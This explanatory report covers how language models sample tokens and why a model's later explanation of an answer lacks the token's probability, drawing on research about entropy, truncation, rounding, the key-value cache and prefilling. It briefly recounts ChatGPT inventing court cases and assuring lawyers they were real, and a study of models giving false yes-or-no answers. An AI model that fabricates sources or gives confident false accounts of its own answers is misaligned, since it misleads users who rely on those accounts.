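# How language models explain a sampled token without seeing its probability

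## From a probability distribution to a single token and its explanation

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a model's vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). A program outside the network, the sampler, picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The network then reads the longer text and computes probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

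A chatbot writes its explanations by the same loop. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the network reads the conversation, including that answer, and computes what text is likely to follow. The conversation contains the token that the sampler picked, but not its probability or the alternative that was nearly picked instead. So a model can write a confident reason for a word when another word was almost equally likely.

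### One step of generation

Everything the network reads at a given step is its context: any standing instructions from the developer, the user's messages, and whatever the model has written so far. From the context the network computes one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

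$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which is a sampling setting rather than part of the network. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1, giving the next-token distribution.

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), works through an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At temperature 1, they become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gaps between the scores, so "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely, with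 probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Temperature changes the gaps between the words' probabilities but not their order. As it approaches zero, the probability of the top word approaches 1, so people also use "temperature zero" to mean greedy decoding, the rule of always choosing the most probable token.

Many samplers also cut off the bottom of the distribution before they draw. The trouble with drawing from all of it, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, is that a vocabulary holds a great many odd tokens. Each is very improbable, but together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences. One remedy, top-k sampling, keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Another, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such methods, describe the advantage of top-p: the set grows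 when the distribution is flat and shrinks when it is peaked, whereas a fixed $k$ throws out good candidates in the first case and lets in bad ones in the second. Either way the tokens outside the set drop to zero and the sampler rescales the rest. In notation close to that of *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), with $V'$ for the set that survives:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{Z} \ \text{ if } i \in V', \qquad q_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j \in V'} p_j$$

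The sampler then draws a token from the distribution. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes the sampler as a function of two inputs, the distribution and a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 that comes from a generator outside the network. Together, these inputs determine the token. A simple version lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains $r$. In the textbook example, "all" covers 0 to 0.44 and "the" covers 0.44 to 0.77, so an $r$ of 0.6 gives "the". Greedy decoding does not use $r$.

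Finally the sampler appends the token to the context. If the word is "all", Jurafsky and Martin show the next distribution giving 0.77 to "the", and the loop goes round again, with the model's own output now part of what it reads. The figure of 0.44 for "all" appears nowhere in that text. (The network also stores intermediate results of its own, and what those contain is a separate matter.)

### Two examples, with their surprise and entropy

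The rest of this report uses two invented cases, both with a temperature of 1 and no truncation. In the near tie, a user asks for a one-word answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. "Yes" has probability 0.52, "No" has 0.48, and the sampler draws "No". In the unlikely draw, a user asks which Jane Austen novel to read first. The model gives 0.97 to *Pride and Prejudice* and 0.03 to *Emma*, and the sampler draws *Emma*. The first token, "Pride" or "Emma", identifies the title, so a single draw decides the answer in both cases.

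Two quantities tell the cases apart. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

$$s = -\ln p_{\text{drawn}}$$

A token's surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Surprise is zero for a token with probability 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. During training, the network predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program calculates the surprise of the token that actually follows. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the average surprise. For an answer of several tokens, the surprises add because the probabilities multiply.

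Entropy is the average surprise to expect from a distribution before anyone draws from it:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the near tie, the entropy is 0.52 × 0.65 + 0.48 × 0.73, or about 0.69 nats. The maximum for two options is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, so the distribution is almost uniform. For the Austen question, the entropy is 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 3.51, or about 0.13 nats.

| | Near tie | Unlikely draw |
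|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Yes 0.52, No 0.48 | *Pride and Prejudice* 0.97, *Emma* 0.03 |
| Token drawn | No | Emma |
| Surprise of the drawn token | 0.73 nats | 3.51 nats |
| Entropy of the distribution | 0.69 nats | 0.13 nats |

In the near tie, the surprise almost equals the entropy, as expected when the model gives two answers similar probabilities. In the unlikely draw, the surprise is 26 times the entropy, because the model strongly favored one answer and the sampler drew another that had a low probability. Flagging tokens by entropy alone would pick out the tomato and miss *Emma*, while flagging them by surprise alone would do the reverse.

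The sampler's settings affect the two cases differently. At temperature 0.5, the chance of *Emma* falls from 3 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. The near tie shifts only slightly, to 0.54 against 0.46, and even at temperature 0.1 the answer "No" would come up 31 times in 100. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 would remove *Emma*, since *Pride and Prejudice* reaches the threshold by itself, but both titles stay in at 0.99 or 0.999. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company lowered its default threshold from 0.999 to 0.99 in May 2025 to improve answers and reduce tool errors.

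Users cannot always turn off random sampling. Barolo notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 no longer accepts a temperature and offers a setting for reasoning effort instead. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 got an error because the model supports only the default of 1. The same thread lists a chat version of GPT-5 that accepts a temperature but does not return log probabilities, so its users can change the token probabilities but cannot see them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also return an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k value.

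### What a user may be asking

"Why did you say that?" can mean at least three things. The user may want a justification, meaning reasons to think the answer is right, or the cause, meaning what led the model to give this answer rather than another. The user may also be politely asking how sure the model was.

Philosophers made a similar distinction about human action long before chatbots existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an act, reasons that motivate the person, and reasons that explain what the person did. In one of its examples, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the minister is corrupt and acts because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If a journalist asks why she did it and she talks about child obesity,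 she gives a good argument for the tax but a false account of why she acted. The parallel with a language model is not exact, since the minister knows her motive and hides it, whereas a model may have nothing to hide. The distinction still applies whether or not a model acts for reasons as people do, because a token has a cause in either case.

In the tomato example, a model asked why it said "No" might reply that a tomato develops from the ovary of a flower and contains seeds, which makes it a fruit. This is a reasonable justification. To test whether it is also the cause, we can keep the context, network and settings the same and change only the random number $r$. The model answers "Yes" if $r$ is below 0.52 and "No" if it is above. The botany is the same in both runs, so it cannot have caused the difference. If the model had sampled "Yes", it could have justified that answer equally well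 by saying that cooks and shoppers treat tomatoes as vegetables.

The botany presumably had some part in the answer. The network learned from text in which people point out that tomatoes are fruits, and without such text "No" might have had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.48. So "because it is a fruit" is a reasonable partial explanation of why "No" was a likely answer. It is a wrong explanation of why the model answered "No" rather than "Yes", which is what most people would take it to mean. This kind of explanation accounts for even less in the case of *Emma*. The model might praise the novel's comedy and construction, and all of the praise could be true, but the network gave *Emma* a probability of 3 percent and made the other book 32 times as likely.

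A true causal explanation of the tomato answer would be that "Yes" and "No" were nearly even and the draw fell on "No". For the Austen question, it would be that *Pride and Prejudice* was the strong favourite but the draw fell on *Emma*, as it does about 3 times in 100. The sampling rule is also part of the explanation. Simmons considers a model that simulates a coin toss and gives "Heads" 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it answers "Heads" every time. If the sampler instead draws the two tokens in proportion to those same probabilities, the result is within about 0.01 of a fair coin. Greedy decoding would change the tomato answer to "Yes", and the true explanation would be that the two options were nearly even and the sampler always takes the most probable token. The choice would no longer depend on chance, but a confident explanation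 of "Yes" would still hide the near tie.

A user asking about tomatoes or novels often needs only the justification. The cause matters when the user wants to know what the model would answer next time. Someone who takes the botanical reply as the cause will expect "No" again from a fresh conversation, and will be wrong 52 times in 100. If they take the praise of *Emma* as the model's settled view and expect the same choice again, they will be wrong 97 times in 100. Users could quickly discover this by repeating the question in several fresh conversations, but few do so when the answer came with a good reason.

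If the model were asked how sure it was about the tomato, an honest reply would be "hardly at all, and if anything I leaned towards Yes". For the novel, it would be "very sure, but of the other book". These replies describe only how strongly the model favoured an answer. Calibration concerns whether answers given a probability of 0.97 are right 97 times in 100.

A single reply could say that the choice was close and happened to fall on "No", then give the case for "No". To write that, the model would need to recover the 0.48, at least approximately, but the word "No" in the conversation looks the same whether its probability was 0.48 or 0.99.

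## Where unlikely and nearly tied tokens occur

Most tokens that a chatbot writes are neither unlikely nor nearly tied. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy at each position in text that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, had written in conversation. The median was 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 nats on ordinary web text without chat formatting. With only two possible tokens, an entropy of 0.02 nats would mean probabilities of about 0.997 and 0.003. An entropy of 1.74 nats is roughly that of a draw among five or six equally likely tokens.

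The two kinds of text differ in authorship, formatting and subject. To isolate authorship, Asvin G. and Lindsey had the model read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other chat models. Entropy was lowest on its own answers, but the difference was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of this size, so authorship explains only a small part of the gap. Some of the effect acts through an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. The base model, which was trained to predict text but not to be a chatbot, had almost the same entropy on its own answers as on those of others.

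*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) also links chat training to low entropy. It compares base and chat-trained Llama models by their branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy, which works as a count of plausible next tokens. A chapter of *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), based on the same study, reports that chat training concentrates probability early in the answer and that written-out reasoning extends this to later positions.

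Chat models often strongly favour one answer, even on questions of taste. Asvin G. and Lindsey collected 50 replies to each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". On all eight, the chat model's most common topic made up a larger share of its replies than the base model's did. A probability of 0.97 for one Jane Austen novel is therefore plausible, though these experiments used older models and simple prompts.

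### The uncertain minority

A median gives little information about the least certain tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, as it worked on competition mathematics at temperature 1. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, but a fifth were above 0.672. The tomato question, at 0.69, would fall just inside that top fifth.

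Not all of those tokens are near ties. A distribution with 0.85 on one token and 0.025 on each of six others also has an entropy of 0.69 nats. About one draw in seven from it will produce one of the six less likely tokens, with a surprise of 3.7 nats.

The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that set the direction of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". Word endings and fragments of code or formulas had the lowest. Wang and colleagues set a separate temperature for the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. Lowering the temperature there hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it at the other positions, where raising it could produce nonsense. After 1,360 steps of further training on problems with checkable answers, about 87 percent of the positions in a larger Qwen model's top fifth were the same as before.

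### Tokens that change the answer

The choice between two likely tokens doesn't always affect the final answer, since "but" and "however" may lead to the same conclusion. One way to find the tokens that do affect it is to replace them and have the model write the rest of the text again. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They generated one answer to each question, in most tasks with step-by-step reasoning. At each position, they replaced the original token with each alternative that had a probability of at least 0.05, and had the model finish the text 30 times. A second model extracted the final answers, which they used to estimate how likely each answer was at each position. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens, so they covered only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

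One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, an actress born in 1967. From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" completely changed the final answers. The model's confidence in its eventual answer rose from about 40 percent at the start of the text to about 100 percent by the last token. Anyone who measured only the surprise of the final answer would conclude that the model had been sure all along.

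In a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that evaluates to 8.9, the correct option. It then assigned a probability of 0.54 to "9" and 0.29 to "8" as the first digit of the result, and the answer became 9.8. Some tokens that decided the answer looked trivial. In one word problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the text continued with an opening bracket or the word "by".

For each task, Bigelow and colleagues counted the answers in which the forecast changed abruptly at some point. They also estimated the chance that the model would complete an answer without sampling an alternative that would have changed the forecast substantially.

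| Task | Answers with an abrupt change | Chance of avoiding every such alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips (CoinFlip) | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names (LastLetter) | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School maths problems (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
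| Short stories with two possible endings (StoryCloze) | 7% | 0.27 |

The figures in the last column are probably too low. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each completion by its probability, although the model had sampled completions in proportion to their probability, so a few likely completions can dominate an estimate and two estimates can differ widely by chance. The column does show how small risks add up. If each of 100 positions had a 1 percent chance of a token that changes the outcome, an answer would avoid every such token about 37 percent of the time.

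### How truncation decides what can appear

Whether an unlikely token can appear depends on the sampler's cut-off. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows this with false answers to yes-or-no questions. Each prompt contained a 20-line equipment log, followed by a question that could be answered from the log. One question was whether more than five entries showed a warning. Seven did, so the true answer was "Yes". Shkolnikov recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before the sampler drew either.

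The test covered 480 states for each of two open models, where a state is a point at which the model was about to answer. After truncation, the false answer could still be sampled in 123 states for Google's Gemma 4 26B and in 31 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. In those states, about one sampled answer in five was false. In the others, the false answer could not be sampled, so the rate was zero. If the one-in-five rate held for both models, false answers would make up about 5 percent of all sampled answers for Gemma and a little over 1 percent for Qwen.

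Those percentages are not a general rate of false answers. Shkolnikov chose counting questions because simple look-up questions left no alternative to sample. Some of the false answers may also be ordinary mistakes, since the models occasionally assigned a higher probability to the false answer. But the models also gave false answers when the true one was more probable, and a reader of the transcript could not have told the two cases apart.

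Top-p sampling makes the cut-off abrupt. Suppose the threshold is 0.95. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.96 and "No" has 0.04, "Yes" is the only token in the set and "No" never appears. If the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06, both tokens stay in the set and "No" appears 6 times in 100. This helps explain why the false answers were so frequent in the reachable states. Truncation had already removed the false answer wherever its probability was very low.

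The threshold can still keep unlikely tokens. If the leading token had a probability of 0.90 and ten others had 0.01 each, the sampler would keep five of those ten. Each of the five would have a surprise of 4.6 nats, more than the 3.5 nats of *Emma*, which the same threshold removes.

### Why greedy decoding leaves near ties in place

Greedy decoding is the strictest form of truncation. It keeps only one token, so it would recommend *Pride and Prejudice* every time. But it doesn't widen a near tie, and the winning token may have less than half of the probability. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models with greedy decoding on different hardware set-ups and examined the points where the outputs split. In one example, a run wrote "know" because "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent. Another run with the same preceding text wrote "have"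 because "have" led "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 percent.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives zero because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting first gives 0.1.

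Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which round coarsely. In the common format BF16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Yuan and colleagues report probabilities that imply the logits of "know" and "have" were 0.125 apart in the first run and almost equal in the second. If the logits were between 16 and 32, a single rounding step would explain the change.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the way a graphics chip schedules its parallel work. Thinking Machines disputes this, pointing out that the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same data, gives identical results. It argues that the main cause is batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size changes with demand, and the software splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many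 other people are using the service.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of his birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". That difference is harmless, but others can affect accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on competition mathematics in 12 hardware configurations, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic.

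Rounding affects near ties far more than lopsided distributions. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated each computation 50 times and found noticeable shifts in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, but hardly any near 0 or 1. The logits themselves varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from the softmax. With two tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes the first token's probability $p$ by approximately

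$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

In the tomato example, the gap is only 0.08. Reducing it by 0.1 lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.52 to 0.495, so greedy decoding switches to "No". The same reduction lowers the probability of *Pride and Prejudice* from 0.970 to 0.967, and the recommendation stays the same.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how often such flips can happen. They ran six small models in two 16-bit formats, and between 49 and 100 percent of the greedy outputs differed between the formats, depending on the model and benchmark. In one test of 100 maths problems, 59 outputs differed. At the token where they split, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. In the outputs that agreed, the median gap at the positions used for comparison was 5.9, which makes the leading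 token about 365 times as likely as the runner-up. When the gap is zero, greedy decoding needs an arbitrary tie-break, such as taking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary.

Only about 1 percent of steps had a gap below 0.001 between the top two tokens, but a flip from one to the other can change all the text that follows. For one model, changing the number format changed whether the final answer was correct on 19 percent of maths problems. Changing the format disturbs the computation more than a change in server load does, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary user would see flips.

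Engineers can make greedy decoding repeatable. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Near ties still occur in such a system, but repeating a question no longer reveals them. A user could ask about the tomato any number of times and always get "Yes", even though "No" had a probability of 0.48.

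## What the network still holds when it writes the explanation

The network computed the 0.48 probability for "No" in the tomato example, so a user could ask the model how close the choice was. Whether the model could answer accurately depends on what remains of the original computation when it writes the reply.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own answer is not really an explanation. Writing the account is "simply another execution of the language model". Explaining how the model produced the answer would require drawing on the training data, the weights or the activations (the network's intermediate results) behind it. If the model has no access to these while it writes, its account cannot reflect them. Sarkar's cautionary example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.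 The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them.

Sarkar is right that no separate faculty of self-inspection starts up when a user asks for reasons. But the impossibility claim depends on a condition that holds only in part for transformers, the kind of network behind most current chatbots. A transformer keeps intermediate results for every token it has processed and uses them when it processes later tokens. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) showed a model a document that includes a version of this reply by a writer known as Janus. Janus points out that information can travel up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, by a vast number of routes. On this view, the claim that language models cannot in principle introspect on their earlier states misdescribes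 the architecture.

The reply shows that some information gets through. It doesn't show that the 0.48 does.

### What each layer stores

A transformer is a stack of layers, 64 of them in the main model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used. Each token starts as a list of numbers that represents the token alone. Every layer revises this list, which can be called the token's state, and passes it up to the next layer. Write $x_t^{(l)}$ for the state of the token at position $t$ when it leaves layer $l$. Leaving out some scaling steps, layer $l$ begins by computing three vectors from the state that enters it:

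$$q_t^{(l)} = W_q^{(l)} x_t^{(l-1)}, \qquad k_t^{(l)} = W_k^{(l)} x_t^{(l-1)}, \qquad v_t^{(l)} = W_v^{(l)} x_t^{(l-1)}$$

These are the query, the key and the value, and the $W$ matrices are part of the network's fixed weights. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the query as what a position is looking for, the key as what a position offers for matching, and the value as the information to combine. The layer compares the token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights $\alpha_{tj}$ with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the values:

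$$a_t^{(l)} = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j^{(l)}$$

This operation is called attention. In a toy example by Hydari and Iqbal, the last position in the context "refund order please" gives 31 percent of its weight to "refund", 44 percent to "order" and 25 percent to itself. The layer adds the result to the token's state. A second component, the feed-forward network, then processes each position separately before the state passes to the next layer.

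Later tokens need the keys and values of earlier ones at every layer, so the software keeps them in a key-value cache. *LKV* (2026) writes the cache after $t$ tokens as

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \{(K^{(l,h)}_{\le t},\, V^{(l,h)}_{\le t})\}$$

with one pair for every layer $l$ and every head $h$, a head being one of several attention operations that a layer runs side by side. The cache exists to save work. As *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) explains, the software can reuse these results at each new step instead of processing the whole preceding text again.

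For the tomato question, the important cache entries are the keys and values from the position just before "No", where the network computed the probabilities 0.52 and 0.48. In a chat, that position is usually the last token of the marker that opens the model's turn. These entries stay in the cache, so the model can use them for every token when it later writes "because a tomato develops from the ovary of a flower". To this extent Sarkar's condition fails, because the model can use traces of the computation that produced its answer when it writes the explanation.

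### Why the logits are missing

The equations above also show what the cache leaves out. Layer $l$ computes its keys and values from the state that enters it, so the last layer, $L$, works from $x^{(L-1)}$. Its own output, $x^{(L)}$, goes only to a final normalization and an output matrix $W_U$, which produce the logits:

$$u = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(x_t^{(L)})$$

In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, this step turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. No attention layer follows it, so the model computes no keys or values from the last layer's output or from the logits. Standard software no longer needs either once the sampler has picked a token.

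The state one layer earlier does leave keys and values, and it may contain nearly the same prediction. The harder problem is that later tokens can read them only late in their own computation. nostalgebraist's blog post *information flow in transformers* compares each layer's keys and values to a block of memory that a token can read only once, when it reaches that layer. Data stored 80 percent of the way up the layers results from more computation than data stored 20 percent of the way up, but a later token can read it only after finishing 80 percent of its own computation.

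Suppose the near tie between "Yes" and "No" becomes clear only in the state that enters layer 60 of 64. A later token can first read it in its own layer 60, which leaves only the rest of that layer and four more to turn it into the first word of an admission that the two were close. Waiting for more tokens doesn't help, because information passed from one token to the next can stay at the same layer or move up, but never down. This is true of all of Janus's many routes. The information can return to the first layer only through the text, as when the model writes "it was close" and those words become input to the next step. A rougher version of the prediction may form in a lower layer, where later tokens can read it with more layers left to use it.

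The restriction makes fast training possible. During training the whole text is available from the start, so the network can process all its tokens in parallel, one layer at a time. If an early layer could read the late-layer results of the previous token, the network would have to process the tokens one after another.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how much the upper layers normally take from earlier tokens in four models with six or seven billion parameters. At a chosen layer, they replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors and let the current token continue as usual. The models answered questions about capital cities as well as before when the replacement happened in roughly the top 30 percent of layers. In another test, they replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" in a question about Italy's capital. This changed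 the answer to "Paris" when done in the lower layers, but the models still answered "Rome" when it was done in the top third.

Random vectors did more harm in other tasks. In single-digit arithmetic, they were harmless only in the top 10 percent of layers, and in a reading test two of the three models never fully recovered. None of these tasks required a model to look up its own earlier prediction, so the results show that late layers often make little use of stored states, but they don't show that late layers can't use them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model could sometimes detect a concept planted only in the cached states of an earlier turn.

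Some newer designs relax the restriction. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a version in which each pass overwrites the keys and values of the previous one. A later token can therefore read the most recent state of every earlier token on its own first pass. Overwriting saves memory but may require special training to preserve accuracy. The cache still doesn't contain the logits, but later tokens can read a nearly finished prediction much earlier in their own computation.

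### Confidence adjustments in the final layer

The last layer can also change the confidence of a prediction after the last write to the cache. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a small group of neurons in the final feed-forward network, called entropy neurons. These neurons have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, because they write to directions of the state that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

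They act through the final normalization, which divides the state by a measure of its size. Adding a large component in an ignored direction makes the state bigger, so the normalization shrinks everything else, including the differences between logits, in proportion. This has the same effect as raising the temperature. If it halved the differences in the Austen example, *Pride and Prejudice* would fall from 0.97 to 0.85 and *Emma* would rise from 0.03 to 0.15, but the order of the titles would stay the same.

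To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the activity of one neuron at a time to its average value and measured how much the model's predictions changed, first normally and then with the normalization held constant. Holding the normalization constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models up to a Llama model with seven billion parameters. Other neurons in the final layer moved the model's predictions towards or away from the general frequency distribution of words.

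These models are old and small by current standards. If larger models work the same way, the network could retrieve from the cache at later tokens that *Pride and Prejudice* was ahead, but not the final margin. It might still estimate the margin, since the cached keys and values partly reflect the state that the neurons respond to. It would have to learn to do this because the neurons' adjustment is not cached.

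### Temperature and the random number

The network receives only the chosen token from the sampler. Hydari and Iqbal describe the network as a fixed series of numerical operations, which gives the same result whenever the weights, tokens and numerical conditions are the same. Training often uses randomness, such as dropout, which sets random activations to zero, but the software turns this off in normal use. The sampler applies the temperature and the random number only after the network has run.

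In the tomato example, a random number of 0.521, which barely missed "Yes", leaves the network in the same state as 0.99 would. *DiFR* (2025) works with a different sampler, which adds a random amount to each logit, in proportion to the temperature, and picks the token with the largest total. The network still receives only the winning token.

The same is true of temperature. Once the sampler has drawn *Emma*, the network's state is identical whether the temperature was 1 or 0.5. Even a model that could read its own logits perfectly might report a probability of 3 percent when the sampler, at temperature 0.5, had used about 0.1 percent. It could do better only if someone wrote the settings into the context as ordinary text.

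### Recomputing the distribution

The cache doesn't contain the 0.48, but anyone with the network's weights and the exact text up to the answer can run the network again and get the same distribution. The model originally wrote its text one token at a time, while the rerun takes in the whole text at once. As nostalgebraist's post explains, the two procedures carry out the same computation.

The software that runs a chatbot sometimes does most of this computation anyway. If it has deleted the cache by the time the user asks for an explanation, it has to run the whole conversation through the network again, which recomputes the state at the position just before "No". Hydari and Iqbal note that multiplying the final states by the output matrix would give the next-token scores at every position, but generation needs only the scores at the last one. The software therefore skips the few remaining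 operations that would produce the 0.48.

Several projects use recomputation to check that a remote computer really ran the model it was supposed to run:

- In the training of *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model, many separate computers generated text and submitted a compact proof of the final states behind it. A validator rebuilt those states from the finished text and compared them with the proof.
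- *EigenAI* (2026) ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with the same type of chip and took a digital fingerprint of each prompt, its logits and its tokens. Across 10,000 runs, all the fingerprints matched.
- *DiFR* also checks the draw. Given the seed, the number that determines the sampler's random sequence, a verifier works out which token the sampler should have picked and compares it with the token that the provider reported.

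What a rerun can recover is therefore quite different from what later tokens can read:

| | Can later tokens read it? | Can a rerun recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The drawn token | Yes, from the first layer up | Yes, it is in the text |
| Keys and values | Yes, each at its own layer | Yes |
| Output of the last layer | No | Yes |
| Logits | No | Yes |
| Temperature and cut-off | No | Only from a record of the settings |
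| Random number | No | Only with the seed |

A person or a program reruns the network from outside. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't trigger a rerun and give the model the result.

Software could also pass the distribution on directly. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, change what the network receives after each draw. Instead of the drawn token alone, it gets a blend of tokens with the weights

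$$w_i = \frac{H p_i + (\beta + 1 - H)\, y_i}{\beta + 1}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for all others, $\beta$ is a setting, and $H$ is the entropy divided by its maximum. With $\beta = 1$ and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the input after the tomato answer would be 98.4 percent "No" and 1.6 percent "Yes". The method raised scores on mathematics, coding and science tests by 1.8 percentage points on average. Zhuang and colleagues did not test whether it changed how the models explained their answers.

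### A drawn token and a prefilled one

In ordinary generation, the network receives a drawn token in the same form as one that someone else supplied. If a developer prefills the tomato answer by writing "No" in the model's turn, the network computes the same keys and values as if the sampler had drawn "No", provided the rest of the context is identical and the text splits into the same tokens. Each possible explanation then has the same probability in both cases.

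Researchers rely on this equivalence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions, pasted its answers into new prompts and studied its confidence in them. They note that the model's internal representation just after the answer is exactly the same whether the answer was pasted in or generated token by token.

So nothing in the network shows that a token was sampled from the model's own prediction. The cache may contain evidence that *Emma* was unlikely, because it keeps traces of the prediction that favoured the other novel. But that evidence would be the same whether the sampler picked the title or a developer typed it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a Llama model could often report that someone had prefilled the start of its answer, and that replacing the cached keys and values of the user's message could reverse what it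 reported. If the sampler had picked the same opening, the model would have been in the same state and just as likely to call it a prefill.

### When the original state is no longer available

All of this assumes the same network, text and arithmetic, which a deployed chatbot may not provide. Of the three, differences in arithmetic, caused by rounding, matter least. *EigenAI* measured differences of only about 0.0000001 in the logits between two types of chip under controlled conditions, but ordinary servers vary more. Fu and colleagues found that rounding shifted token probabilities by similar amounts in all four models they tested. A rerun of the tomato question might therefore give "No" a probability of 0.47 or 0.50 instead of 0.48, which would still be a near tie.

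A change of model matters more. If a provider updates a chatbot between the answer and the question about it, or passes the follow-up to a smaller model, a different network writes the explanation. That network computes its own keys and values from the text, so any traces in the cache come from its own processing of the conversation. If the new network would have given "No" a probability of 0.9, as it might, nothing it holds would indicate a near tie.

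The cache can also be incomplete. Long conversations take up a lot of memory, and methods such as *LKV* save space by learning which keys and values to delete. The deleted entries could include those from just before "No". The model would then write its explanation without them, although it could still be rerun on the text.

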